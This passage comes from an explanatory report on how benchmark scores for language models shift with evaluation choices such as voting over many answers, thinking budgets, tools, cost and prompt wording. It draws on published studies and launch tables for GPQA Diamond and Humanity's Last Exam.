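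Pass@N is more useful where, as in hacking, answers can be checked quickly and reliably. A programmer can run the tests on 100 candidate programs and keep one that passes. Brown (2025), in an Oxford thesis, found that the share of problems solved by at least one sample often keeps growing steadily as the number of samples grows 10,000-fold. With automatic checking to identify correct solutions, a small Llama model with eight billion parameters beat GPT-4o's single attempts on every task in the study.

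Humanity's Last Exam is an in-between case, since its short exact answers are hard to guess and also hard to check. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) tested six leading models on 100 of the exam's questions that weren't multiple choice. It compared one long run with ten shorter runs that used the same total number of tokens. The long run solved 41.7% of the questions, while 60.6% were solved by at least one of the ten short runs. Each run could submit many answers and counted as a success if any was right, so even the lower figure isn't a single-attempt score.

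Most of the benefit in the same experiment came from the answer key. When the software reported whether each submission was correct, repeated submissions added 25.2 points to the models' first-answer score on this exam. Without that feedback they added 9.3 points, and even that gain depended on the evaluator knowing which submission to credit. McFadyen and colleagues mention a small pilot in which a language model chose among the answers and recovered much of the gap on some benchmarks, but they don't say that it did so on science questions. They also found that newer models generally gained less from splitting their budget across parallel runs, but this pattern is rough because they tested only six models.

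### Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 84.8%

The best-known combined score on GPQA comes from Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025). Anthropic gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet computation equivalent to 256 independent samples per question, with a thinking budget of up to 64,000 tokens, and used a learned scoring model to choose the answer. The model scored 84.8% overall and 96.5% in physics. Anthropic's release table listed 78.2% for one attempt with extended thinking, or about 13 fewer correct answers, as reported in Beebom's *Anthropic Releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet Unified Reasoning Model Before OpenAI*. Outside testers measured slightly lower scores for single answers, with Microsoft averaging 76.8% and Vals AI getting 75.3%.

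Anthropic plotted majority voting, the scoring model and pass@N as separate lines, and disclosed that this kind of parallel computation "isn't available in our newly-deployed model". In the Interconnects newsletter article *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling*, Lambert warned that the pass@N line is "not an actual evaluation result", because it only shows whether any of the samples was correct.

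Customers could generate many answers with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but they didn't have the scoring model Anthropic used to reach 84.8%. According to Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, customers could set their own thinking budget and paid $15 per million output tokens. If every sample had used its full budget of 64,000 tokens, 256 samples would have cost $246 for one question. The real cost would have been lower, since the model usually stopped well short of its budget. Customers could then have taken a vote over those samples. The 84.8% score is informative about what the underlying model could be made to do, but it is 6.6 points too high as a description of the product on sale that day.

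Combined scores were sometimes copied without the label identifying them as combined. Keenable's *Claude’s highest reported GPQA score rose 59.4 points in 27 months*, a web page that is a fair example of this though not an authority, lists the highest reported score for each Claude release. It gives 65.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 84.8% for 3.7 Sonnet and 79.6% for Claude Opus 4, which came out three months later. A reader would conclude that Anthropic made a huge jump and then went backwards. Using 78.2% for 3.7 Sonnet instead reduces the jump from 20 points to 13 and turns the drop into a small gain.

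### The Grok 3 chart

A few days before Anthropic's announcement, Elon Musk's company xAI had started a public argument about the same issue. In xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), the company announced that Grok 3 had scored 93.3% on the 2025 AIME with its "highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)", meaning a majority vote over 64 answers. The argument was over the comparison with o3-mini-high, OpenAI's o3-mini at its highest effort setting, which had 86.6% from single attempts. The news site Data Phoenix set out the figures:

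| Model | One attempt | Vote over 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini-high | 86.6% | not in the comparison |

OpenAI's model scored higher than both versions of Grok on single attempts, but xAI put both versions ahead by comparing Grok's score from a vote with OpenAI's score from a single attempt. An OpenAI employee objected on X. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, called the accusation "completely wrong" and replied, "We just used the same method you guys used", according to LatestLY.

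He had a point about the style of the chart. OpenAI had also drawn solid bars for single attempts and shaded extensions for 64 votes when it launched o1, and xAI had published Grok's single-attempt scores. But OpenAI's o1 chart showed the extensions for both its old model and its new one. When OpenAI later compared o3-mini-high with o1, as Data Phoenix explains, it gave the vote to o1, which still lost, making o3-mini-high's lead more convincing. Grok's lead over o3-mini-high is impossible to interpret because only Grok got the vote, and the comparison doesn't show what o3-mini-high would have scored with 64 votes.

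The Grok figures also show how much voting can raise scores when the answers are numbers. Grok 3 gained 16 points and the smaller Grok model gained 8.8, which reversed their order as well.

The dispute was about mathematics, but xAI's science score had a similar problem. The release announcement reports 84.6% for Grok 3 on GPQA Diamond with reasoning turned on, and mentions the vote only in the sentence about AIME. The DeepLearning.AI article *Budget for Reasoning to the Token* describes the 84.6% as a majority vote over 64 tries. It compares that score with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 84.8%, which it says came from a scoring model with the computation of 256 samples, and with 79.7% for o3-mini at high effort, which seems to come from one ordinary answer. The five-point gap between o3-mini and the other two is about as large as the gain that combining answers can produce by itself.

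### Combined answers in 2026

It is hard to find a 2026 release that headlines a GPQA score based on voting across many answers. OpenAI's September launch table describes scores by effort level. Independent results from Vals AI were within one point of OpenAI's figures for four of the models in the table (GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5).

That doesn't prove that no developer used a vote. A model that misses only ten or so questions has little to gain from voting, so a vote might add just a point, which would be hard to distinguish from noise. Older models are a slightly better test because they had more room to improve. Epoch AI compared developers' GPQA Diamond scores with its own runs for eight models, up to and including GPT-5, and found no evidence that voting had inflated any of the developers' scores. The standard errors were two to three points, so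 the comparison would probably have detected an undisclosed gain as large as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's but not one as small as o1's.

Some of this combining now happens inside the product rather than in the test set-up. Grok 4 Heavy, a version of xAI's 2025 model that runs several agents on one problem, scored 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, against 38.6% for the ordinary version with tools, according to Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*. Unlike Claude's parallel mode, it was on sale, for $300 a month, as Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025) reported. A customer who asks Grok 4 Heavy one question gets one reply, so this can reasonably be called a single attempt by the product, though not by the underlying model. A table that lists it beside ordinary models needs to make that distinction clear.

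### A vote against one human expert

Developers often compare GPQA scores with those of human experts, and combining many answers into one can change whether a model outscores them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below the 81.3% achieved by the original project's experts when it gave one answer per question, but above it when its answers were combined. Both Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1 beat the 69.7% achieved by OpenAI's own experts with either method.

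The simplest objection to comparing a vote with an expert is that the expert answered once. A matching comparison would use a panel of experts who also voted, and a panel might do much better than its members. If each expert independently had a 70% chance of getting each question right, and each answer were simply right or wrong, a majority vote of five would score about 84%. Real experts' mistakes wouldn't be fully independent, because some questions are hard for everyone. But chemists who trained in different places probably make more varied mistakes than 64 answers from one model.

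One argument for counting the combined answer is that a person's single attempt can include more checking than a model's single reply. An expert can work a problem twice, notice that the results disagree and start again before choosing an answer. Voting across several replies gives a model a crude version of this. It mattered more for GPT-4o, which answered quickly, than for a reasoning model that can already check its own work.

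Cost is another reason to count the vote as the model's score. In Vals AI's results, GPT-5.6 Sol used about 4,800 tokens per question, which costs roughly ten cents at $20 per million output tokens. Sixty-four answers would cost about $6, less than most specialists would charge for half an hour. Someone deciding whether to consult the model or a chemist should care about getting the best answer for the money, and needn't mind that the model's answer came from a vote.

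A score from a vote over many answers is a fair basis for a claim about what a system can deliver at a stated price. Most readers, however, take a headline about such a score to mean that the model knows more science than an expert, and the vote is poor evidence for that. A single-attempt score is better evidence, though still imperfect. A pass@N score is comparable with a person's score only if the person can also name several options and have an examiner pick the right one.

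### What would settle the question

An independent tester could cheaply measure how much the choice of rule changes current models' scores. The tester could draw 64 answers per GPQA Diamond question from each leading model and publish how often the model chose each option on each question. That is 12,672 answers per model, which would cost about $1,200 at GPT-5.6 Sol's token use and price. Anyone could then calculate the average, the majority vote and pass@N from the same data, or apply a stricter standard, such as counting only questions the model nearly always gets right.

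The choice of rule would hardly matter on this test if voting added less than a point for every model and didn't change their ranking, and developers could then report single-attempt accuracy without giving anything up. But if voting added three points for one model and nothing for another, a table that used only one rule would hide a real difference between them. The o1 results suggest that the gains will be small for models that reason at length, but those results come from one company's models in 2024. The same experiment is more urgent for newer tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, because scores there have much further to rise and wrong answers can differ from one another.

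A scoring model also needs to be tested on questions that nobody used to train it, and paired with several developers' models, to see whether it recognises good science or only the patterns of the model it was trained with. Comparing models with people requires a panel of perhaps five specialists who answer each question separately, with enough time to check their work. The tester could then compare the specialists' individual scores with a model's single-attempt score, and their vote with the model's vote.

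## How much computation should a model be allowed per question?

A tester can use more computation on a question by drawing many answers from the model and combining them, or by letting the model reason for longer before it gives a single answer. Most developers now sell their leading models with a setting for longer reasoning, and turning it on can raise a science benchmark score by more than ten points.

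### How a model uses longer thinking

A language model does a similar amount of calculation for each token it produces. If it must reply with a letter straight away, it can do very little calculation to work out the physics. If it can write out its working first, each new token can build on earlier ones, which researchers call serial computation. In the energy question from GPQA, the model could write down the energy spread, compare it with each option, and correct mistakes along the way.

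A reasoning model normally stops thinking on its own by producing a marker that ends the thinking and begins the answer. A thinking budget limits how long the model can think, while an effort level changes how long it tends to think. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI's effort levels run from none to max, Anthropic's run from low to max, and Google has its own scale. The names of these levels don't reliably indicate how much computation a model uses. When *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, raised GPT-5.6 Terra to high effort, the model used only 12% more tokens and its score didn't improve.

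Researchers can set how long an open model reasons. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) did this by inserting the marker that ends the reasoning once the model had used up its budget, and by adding the word "Wait" if the model was about to stop early.

Raising the token budget makes no difference to a model that already stops well below it. Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, ran models on ten multiple-choice tests, including SuperGPQA but not GPQA. Given a budget of 8,192 thinking tokens, the models used 7% to 20% of it on average. Raising the budget from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added only 0.5 to 2.1 points. Readers can therefore learn little about how long a model thought from a footnote that gives only the budget.

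### When a limit cuts off the answer

Limits matter more for models that reason at length, and some hosting companies impose lower ones than they advertise. Suppose a model would get 90% of a test right with no limit, but a limit cuts off its reply to one question in ten. These are mostly harder questions, and with more room it would have got 60% of them right. The evaluator now has a choice:

- Marking the unfinished replies wrong gives a score of 84%.
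- Closing the thinking early and asking for an answer gives 88.5%, if 45% of those rushed answers are right.
- Leaving the unfinished replies out of the count gives 93%, which is higher than the model would have scored with no limit at all.

Leaving out replies that exceed a token limit raises the score because long replies tend to go with hard questions. Balachandran and colleagues found that the GPQA questions o1 got right on all five runs were concentrated among those with short replies. *Test-Time Compute Games* (2026) counted only replies within 2,048 tokens when it measured small reasoning models on GPQA. Its scores cover only the questions those models could finish within that limit, so they aren't comparable with ordinary GPQA scores.

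### What a doubling of tokens adds

The biggest gain usually comes from turning thinking on. *Exstill* reports that Qwen3 4B, a small open model, scores 41.7% on graduate-level science without thinking and 55.9% with it. If the test has four options per question, the guessing formula puts the share of questions answered without guessing at 22% and 41%. The gain varies a lot between models. In Preet and colleagues' tests, thinking added 12.7 points for GPT-5.4 but only 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4. Their prompt asked for only the answer, so part of GPT-5.4's gain may come from being able to write out any working at all.

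After that, each doubling of tokens usually adds about the same number of points. Anthropic reported this logarithmic pattern for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on mathematics. Each gain therefore takes more computation than the last, and the fifth doubling adds 16 times as many tokens as the first for about the same improvement.

Wani, Dholakia and Ellison (2026), in *The Reasoning Tax*, used data from Artificial Analysis to measure what models gain from the last step up in effort. They report the change in score and also that change divided by the growth in tokens, so it is possible to work out the growth in tokens and the gain per doubling:

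| Model and step | Test | Growth in tokens | Change in score | Change per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high to extra high | GPQA Diamond | 1.7 times | +0.3 | +0.4 |
| GPT-5.5, high to extra high | Humanity's Last Exam | about 1.7 times | +1.3 | about +1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high to max | GPQA Diamond | 2.7 times | −1.7 | −1.2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, high to max | Humanity's Last Exam | 1.6 times | +2.4 | +3.7 |

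For these two models, scores on GPQA Diamond level off by high effort, while scores on Humanity's Last Exam keep rising with more thinking. The GPQA changes are small enough to be noise, since GPT-5.5 gains about half a question and DeepSeek loses three or four. Wani and colleagues leave estimates of uncertainty on individual problems to later work. This result alone doesn't show that maximum effort makes DeepSeek worse at science.

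A curve can also flatten because few questions are left that the model gets wrong. Patel and colleagues avoid some of this in GIM by measuring ability in logits, a scale based on the odds of a right answer. Going from low to medium thinking added an average of 0.37 logits on quantitative reasoning. In the simplest version of such a scale, that raises a 50% chance of success to 59%, but a 90% chance only to 93%. GPT-5.4 Pro gained 0.012 logits from high to extra high, well within the margin of error, so its curve had levelled off even on a scale that allows for the shrinking number of wrong answers.

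### Why more thinking doesn't always help

*When More Thinking Hurts* found that early tokens added 3.2 points per 500 for one of its two models, and that tokens beyond about 12,000 lowered accuracy. Accuracy peaked at around 1,500 tokens on easy problems, while the hardest ones benefited up to about 8,000. A model that has already reached the right answer can switch to a wrong one if it has to continue. But adding "Wait" makes a model continue after it would have stopped, so the decline may be steeper than in a product whose developer trained the model to use high effort.

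*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) repeated each test 30 times, which makes noise a less likely explanation. Its six tasks included Humanity's Last Exam and SciBench, a set of science problems. More reasoning effort raised cost without reliably improving quality. More expensive models didn't consistently score higher either. DeepSeek R1 was the most expensive of the 12 models and had the lowest average score, while DeepSeek V3.2 cost about a nineteenth as much and came second. These averages aren't limited to science, since they also include tasks such as sonnet writing.

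Wani and colleagues classify GPQA Diamond as a test of recall and argue that thinking can't recover a fact the model never learned. Their view seems too sweeping for the physics questions, many of which a model can work out from a few known laws. It fits the biology questions better, since these may depend on knowing what a particular enzyme does.

Differences between subjects support this distinction. OpenAI's launch table for o1 compares its single-attempt scores with those of GPT-4o, which answered without long thinking. Physics rose by 33 points from GPT-4o's 59.5%, chemistry by 24.5 points from 40.2%, and biology by less than 8 points from 61.6%. Chemistry had the most room to improve but gained less than physics. However, the two models also differ in training, and there were only 19 biology questions, so each is worth about five points. Balachandran and colleagues found that all the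 reasoning models they tested did worse on chemistry and biology than on physics, although they spent more tokens on them. Harder questions also prompt longer thinking, so this result doesn't show that extra thinking helps less in those subjects.

### Products that make several attempts before replying

OpenAI, Google and xAI have sold modes that explore several lines of reasoning and return one reply. They disclose little about how these modes work. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said the Pro version used parallel computation, but not how many attempts it made or how it chose between them. Google described Gemini 2.5 Deep Think as generating many ideas at once and revising or combining them.

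The gains from extra computation are larger on the harder exam. Without tools, GPT-5 Pro scored 88.4% on GPQA Diamond and the standard GPT-5 scored 85.7%, a difference of about five questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, they scored 30.7% and 24.8%. Deep Think scored 34.8% on that exam, compared with 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is the standard model despite its name. At launch, a subscription cost $200 a month for GPT-5 Pro and $250 for Deep Think. OpenAI later charged developers $120 per million output tokens for GPT-5 Pro, 12 times the price of GPT-5.

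"Single attempt" is ambiguous for products like Grok 4 Heavy, which may draft several hidden solutions and discard most of them before giving the customer one reply. Even a standard product may use more than one model. GPT-5 sends each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, depending on how complex the request seems.

Artificial Analysis's November 2026 results label models by effort, as "max", "xhigh" or "high". Readers can't tell from these labels whether a model followed one line of reasoning or several before replying. Parallel modes can also have effort levels, as GPT-5.4 Pro does, so a developer can run several lines of reasoning and lengthen each one at the same time. An outside tester may be unable to count the attempts but can record the cost and response time, so that readers can see whether a three-point lead cost twelve times as much.

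### Calculators and search engines

Tools give a model computation or information that its own reasoning can't easily supply. With code execution, it can write and run a short program, which removes most arithmetic slips and lets it simulate a process or check thousands of cases. With web search, it can look up a melting point or read a paper. The 2025 scores on Humanity's Last Exam show how much this can add:

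| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 24.8% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 30.7% | 42.0% |
| Grok 4 | 25.4% | 38.6% |

Tools added 10 to 13 points to each model's score, so GPT-5 with tools beat GPT-5 Pro without them. A table that mixed scores with and without tools would be just as misleading for newer models. On GPQA Diamond, where many questions need the right idea more than a precise calculation, code execution raised GPT-5's score by only 1.6 points.

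Whether a test should allow tools depends on the claim its score is meant to support. Chemists use calculators and databases, so a score with tools is a better guide to how useful the model would be at work, while a score without them is a better guide to what the model itself knows and can work out. Comparing one developer's model with tools to a rival's without them is hard to defend.

Web search can also lead a model to the answers themselves, because the answers to Humanity's Last Exam are public along with the questions. Suppose a model finds the answer key for 5% of the questions, and would otherwise have got a quarter of those right. Its score rises by nearly four points, which is more than a third of what GPT-5 gained from tools. This can happen without any attempt to cheat, since pasting a question into a search engine is a sensible way to start. An evaluator can block the sites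 that host the questions and check the search logs for leaks, but copies and discussions of the questions also appear on other sites. Code execution without internet access avoids this problem, so it makes sense to report its results separately from those with search.

### The case for equal cost

People who pay for answers have a good reason to compare models at the same cost. A model that scores 92% for a dollar per question may be less useful to them than one that scores 90% for a cent. Comparing at equal cost also makes it harder for a developer to outscore other models in a launch table by using computation that few customers would pay for.

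Allowing two models the same number of tokens is a poor way to equalize their costs. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) compares two models that both scored 53 on its Intelligence Index, which averages several tests. Gemini 4 Argon used 62,000 output tokens per task and GPT-6 Astra used 27,000. But with Google's launch discount, Argon cost $1.99 per task, while Astra cost $3.26. Once the discount ends, Argon will cost $3.98 per task, more than Astra, even if neither model changes.

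The price also depends on who runs the model. Wani and colleagues calculate that running Qwen3.5-397B on GPQA Diamond costs $4.89 at published cloud prices but $0.19 on their own machines. The lower figure assumes that the machines are busy all the time. A comparison at "equal cost" should state the date and price list used and, for open models, the supplier.

### The case for each model's best setting

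Setting the same limit on tokens or spending for every model can hide what a model that reasons at length could do. An extra dollar hardly matters to a researcher stuck on one hard problem, and it matters even less to someone assessing whether a model could help make a weapon. Low limits can also understate a field's progress, as GPT-5.1's two-minute run on GPQA Diamond would.

A model can score lower at a higher effort setting. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) lists Neon's score on GDP.pdf, which it used to test visual reasoning, as 33.4% with high effort and 28.0% with extra high. A developer that tries every level and reports the maximum will therefore get the better result, which a customer who picks the top level might not.

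The last few points can also be expensive. On the Intelligence Index, Neon at high effort matched Gemini 4 Carbon's score of 60 for less than half of Carbon's $7.76 per task, or under $3.88. At extra high effort, Neon scored 61 and cost $6.44 per task. A table of best scores would list only the 61, so readers wouldn't know that the extra point raised the cost by more than 65%.

### A curve instead of a single score

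Someone who wants equal cost and someone who wants the best setting can both use a curve of accuracy against cost. Take two hypothetical models, one that gains a point per doubling of cost and one that gains 2.5:

| Cost per question | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 86% | 80% |
| 4 cents | 88% | 85% |
| 16 cents | 90% | 90% |
| 64 cents | 92% | 95% |

At 4 cents per question, model A scores three points higher than model B, but at the top setting it scores three points lower. A table showing only one of these settings would be accurate but would lead some readers to choose the wrong model. With the full curve, the hospital with a million routine questions can choose A, and the laboratory with a single difficult question can choose B.

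Publishing such curves for GPQA Diamond would cost little. At GPT-5.6 Sol's ten cents per question, one pass costs about $20. If that were the price at the highest effort level, sixteen passes at each of five levels would cost at most about $1,600, and less in practice because lower levels use fewer tokens. Larger suites cost more. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra (max)* reports a cost of $3,013 to run that model once through the company's nine-test index, which then included GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam.

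An evaluator who plots a curve must still choose its horizontal axis. Neon used about 15% more output tokens per task than Carbon, but cost 17% less and finished in 21 minutes instead of 36, so which model looks more efficient depends on whether the axis shows tokens, dollars or minutes. Tokens and time are worth publishing alongside the price, because readers can update the price later. Each point also needs enough repeated runs to distinguish a real bend in the curve from noise. A company that wants to announce a single score must still pick a point, but readers could then see where it lies on the curve.

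### The same 75% for 30 cents and for 0.04 cents

A score reported without its cost goes out of date quickly because the cost of reaching the same score falls fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI what it costs to reach 75% on GPQA Diamond. In January 2025, a new OpenAI model did it for about $0.30 per question. Just under 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did it for $0.0004. The cost of one pass through all 198 questions fell from about $59 to $0.08. Roodman and Bye call the earlier model o3, but the release date they give, 31 January, is that of the smaller o3-mini.

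A table that listed 75% for both models would show no progress, even though one is 725 times cheaper to use than the other. The fall in price also complicates comparisons between old and new models at equal cost, because the 30 cents that once bought one answer now buys more than 700 from Luna, enough to take a vote among them.

Epoch AI uses curves like the one above. According to *当“思考”开始像电一样便宜* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, it varies each model's thinking budget, plots accuracy against cost, and overlays the curves to find the cheapest way to reach a given score. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. The decline is about 66% a quarter just after a model first reaches a score and slows to 32% two years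 later.

Other estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things. In March 2025, Epoch AI found that the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions had fallen 40-fold a year. That was the price per token, which doesn't account for the extra tokens that reasoning models use. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimated declines of about threefold to a thousandfold a year across different tests and score levels. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices dropped.

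Zhu's result and Epoch AI's can both be true. The lowest price of reaching an old score can fall sharply while customers move to newer models that think for longer. Epoch AI's figure is more relevant to someone reading an old launch table because it holds the score fixed. But the figure relies on prices, and Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, objected that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall may be subsidy.

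Costs are also falling quickly among the top-scoring models. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, matched the index score of September's GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. A developer that compares its new model's score with a rival's from six months earlier may be comparing results obtained on quite different budgets.

### Measuring the whole range

An independent tester could run each leading model at every effort level on GPQA Diamond and on a harder test with new, unpublished questions. The tester would need to repeat each test about 16 times at each level and record tokens, cost, time and unfinished replies. Reporting physics, chemistry and biology separately would show whether extra thinking helps mainly where a model can derive the answer, but Diamond has only 19 biology questions and the comparison would need many more.

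A single score would do little harm if one model led at every cost, because the choice of setting would change the size of its lead but not the ranking. But if two models swapped places within the range of costs that customers pay, any single ranking would be wrong for some customers.

The tester could judge parallel modes by spending the same amount on the standard model and taking a vote among its answers. If a Pro or Heavy mode did no better than the vote, customers would be paying for convenience, and the mode's score would belong beside other voted scores. If it clearly did better, it would be choosing answers in a way that customers couldn't reproduce with a simple vote. Running the same new questions with no tools, with code only, and with both code and search would show how much each tool adds when no answer key is online.

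## Do prompt wording, option order and temperature still matter?

Rewording a prompt, reordering the answer options or changing the temperature costs nothing extra, unlike longer thinking or extra answers. These changes often moved older models' scores by several points, but the effects are usually small in models that reason at length. However, the evidence on option order is mixed, and few researchers have tested the leading models of 2026.

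### Four harnesses, four templates

The table shows the default GPQA Diamond settings of the four harnesses Epoch AI compared. Two come from OpenAI, one from the research group EleutherAI and one from Groq, a company that hosts open models.

| Harness | What the prompt asks for | System prompt | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| lm-evaluation-harness (EleutherAI) | The correct answer, after step-by-step thinking | None | 0 for hosted models |
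| simple-evals (OpenAI) | Step-by-step thinking, then a last line giving the letter | Depends on the model | 0.5 |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI) | A final answer of A, B, C or D | None | 1.0 |
| openbench (Groq) | A last line giving the letter | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

The openbench prompt is the simple-evals prompt without the sentence about thinking step by step. Simple-evals also varies the system prompt by model. OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 get the one-line system prompt that openbench uses, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.7 Sonnet get a much longer one, and reasoning models get none.

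Epoch AI ran OpenAI's open model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond at high reasoning effort with different prompts and temperatures. The average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a gap of about 12 of the 198 questions. The differences weren't statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when Epoch AI kept the settings the same. But the score from a single pass through the questions has a standard error of about three points at this level, so the test could easily have missed a real effect of two or three points, which would be enough to reorder most of the leading models on the benchmark.

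### Worked examples and "think step by step"

Few-shot prompting means putting a few solved questions before the real one. Early language models had mostly learned to continue text, and the examples showed them what kind of continuation the evaluator wanted. If the examples included working, the model tended to write out working too. Models trained to follow instructions need such examples less. Step-by-step prompting has a similar effect using one sentence that asks the model to work through the problem in steps, but a model that already reasons before answering should gain little from it.

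Preet and colleagues tested eight prompting techniques on ten multiple-choice tests. Eight models that didn't reason on their own averaged 48.3% when the prompt asked only for the answer and 52.7% when it included a step-by-step instruction. They reached 53.0%, which isn't significantly better, with a technique closer to few-shot prompting, in which the model first writes its own related example questions. Four open models that did reason scored 70.8% with the plain prompt, and no technique improved on that. Most techniques scored within half a point of the plain prompt, but having the model write a background document first lowered the score by three points.

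In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School (2025) tested prompt wording on GPQA Diamond. They compared "Think step by step" with an instruction to answer directly without any explanation or thinking, and asked each question 25 times per prompt.

| Model | Reasoning model? | Change in average score with "Think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
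| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | +13.5 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | +11.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | No | +4.4 (not significant) |
| o4-mini | Yes | +3.1 |
| o3-mini | Yes | +2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | −3.3 |

A higher average score didn't always mean more reliable answers. Telling Gemini 1.5 Pro to reason step by step lowered the share of questions it got right on all 25 tries by 17.2 percentage points. Writing out its reasoning can help a model solve a hard question, but it also creates more chances to make a mistake on an easy one.

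These gains look larger than they would in ordinary use, because the comparison prompt told the models not to reason. When the researchers gave no instruction, many models wrote out some reasoning anyway. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) found that the choice of baseline can change which models seem to benefit most. On two mathematics tests, switching between asking for a direct answer and forcing one reversed which model gained more in 20% to 28% of model pairs. Rewording the step-by-step instruction did so in only about 2%. A developer that let its own model reason but gave a rival a "letter only" prompt could therefore create a ten-point lead between two equally good older models.

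### 158,400 answers from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini

The most thorough test of small wording changes on GPQA Diamond is the Wharton group's first. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting Science Report 1*, put all 198 questions to GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini 100 times with each of four prompts, at temperature 0:

- The formatted prompt asked "What is the correct answer to this question" and told the model to reply in the form "The correct answer is" followed by its choice.
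- The unformatted prompt left out the instruction about the form of the reply.
- The polite prompt began "Please answer the following question."
- The commanding prompt began "I order you to answer the following question."

The researchers then counted a question as correct by three standards: right on all 100 tries, on at least 90, or on at least 51. The table shows how far each result was above or below 25%, the score they used for random guessing.

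| Model and prompt | All 100 right | At least 90 right | At least 51 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, formatted | +5.1 | +11.1 | +21.7 |
| GPT-4o, unformatted | −3.5 | +5.1 | +20.7 |
| GPT-4o, "Please" | −1.5 | +6.1 | +20.2 |
| GPT-4o, "I order" | −3.0 | +7.6 | +23.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, formatted | +4.5 | +7.6 | +14.1 |
| GPT-4o mini, unformatted | −8.1 | −2.0 | +17.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, "Please" | −9.6 | −1.0 | +17.7 |
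| GPT-4o mini, "I order" | −8.6 | −2.0 | +12.1 |

Meincke and colleagues stress that at the strictest standard neither model did significantly better than guessing. That comparison depends on how the guesser behaves. Someone who picked one letter per question and stuck to it 100 times would score 25% by all three standards. Someone who guessed afresh each time would score practically zero by all three, since the chance of even 51 lucky guesses out of 100 is about one in 47 million. With the formatted prompt, GPT-4o got about 60 questions right all 100 times, which is poor for a product but not a result that guessing afresh would produce.

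Removing the format instruction lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.6 points at the strictest standard and GPT-4o mini's by about 12. At the 51% standard, it made no significant difference to either model. The instruction therefore seems to have made the answers more consistent without making many more of them right, probably because a model told to begin with "The correct answer is" has to choose an answer within a few words, whereas a free reply can follow a different line of reasoning on each try. The polite and commanding prompts gave similar results to the unformatted one, which suggests that they also lacked the format instruction.

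The effect of politeness depends on the question. On one question, GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often with "Please" than with "I order", and on another it was right 63 points less often. With 100 tries per prompt, chance would rarely produce a gap of even 20 points on a given question. Yet the ten largest swings in each direction nearly cancel, shifting the average over the whole test by only 0.4 points. At the 51% standard, "I order" did slightly better for GPT-4o and "Please" did better for GPT-4o mini.

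Temperature 0 probably makes these swings larger. If a model gives options B and C almost equal probability, a slight change in the prompt can change which is more likely, and at temperature 0 the model will then choose that option nearly every time. There is no reason to expect a polite prompt to shift more of these near-ties towards the right answer than away from it.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, also found that average scores stayed stable even though results on individual questions varied. They tested seven models on several benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, with 12 prompt templates each, and concluded that rigid marking caused much of the sensitivity that earlier studies had reported. But people also checked the answers of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, to 50 Diamond questions. The model was right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12 on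 only 52% of the questions, although its total score changed little with the wording.

### Threats, tips and toddlers

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at Wharton then tested some popular advice in *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?* (2025). On five models, they tried eight additions to the plain prompt, including an offer of a trillion-dollar tip and a threat to kick a puppy. Only five of the 40 comparisons on GPQA Diamond were statistically significant, where chance alone would produce about two, and the effects were small. Scores on single questions again moved by up to 36 points.

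The prompt that failed most clearly was written as an email and warned the model that it would be shut down if it got the question wrong. Gemini 1.5 Flash sometimes replied to the email instead of answering the question. On another test, a long story about a mother with cancer raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by nearly ten points but had no comparable effect on the other models.

Expert personas did no better. In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) told six models that they were world-class experts in various fields, and no expert persona reliably raised any model's GPQA Diamond score. Matching the expert to the subject of the question didn't help either. Telling o4-mini that it was a layperson, a young child or a toddler lowered its score, but the young child persona raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 9.8 points. The researchers regard that gain as a quirk of one model, which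 is reasonable because it is a single result out of dozens.

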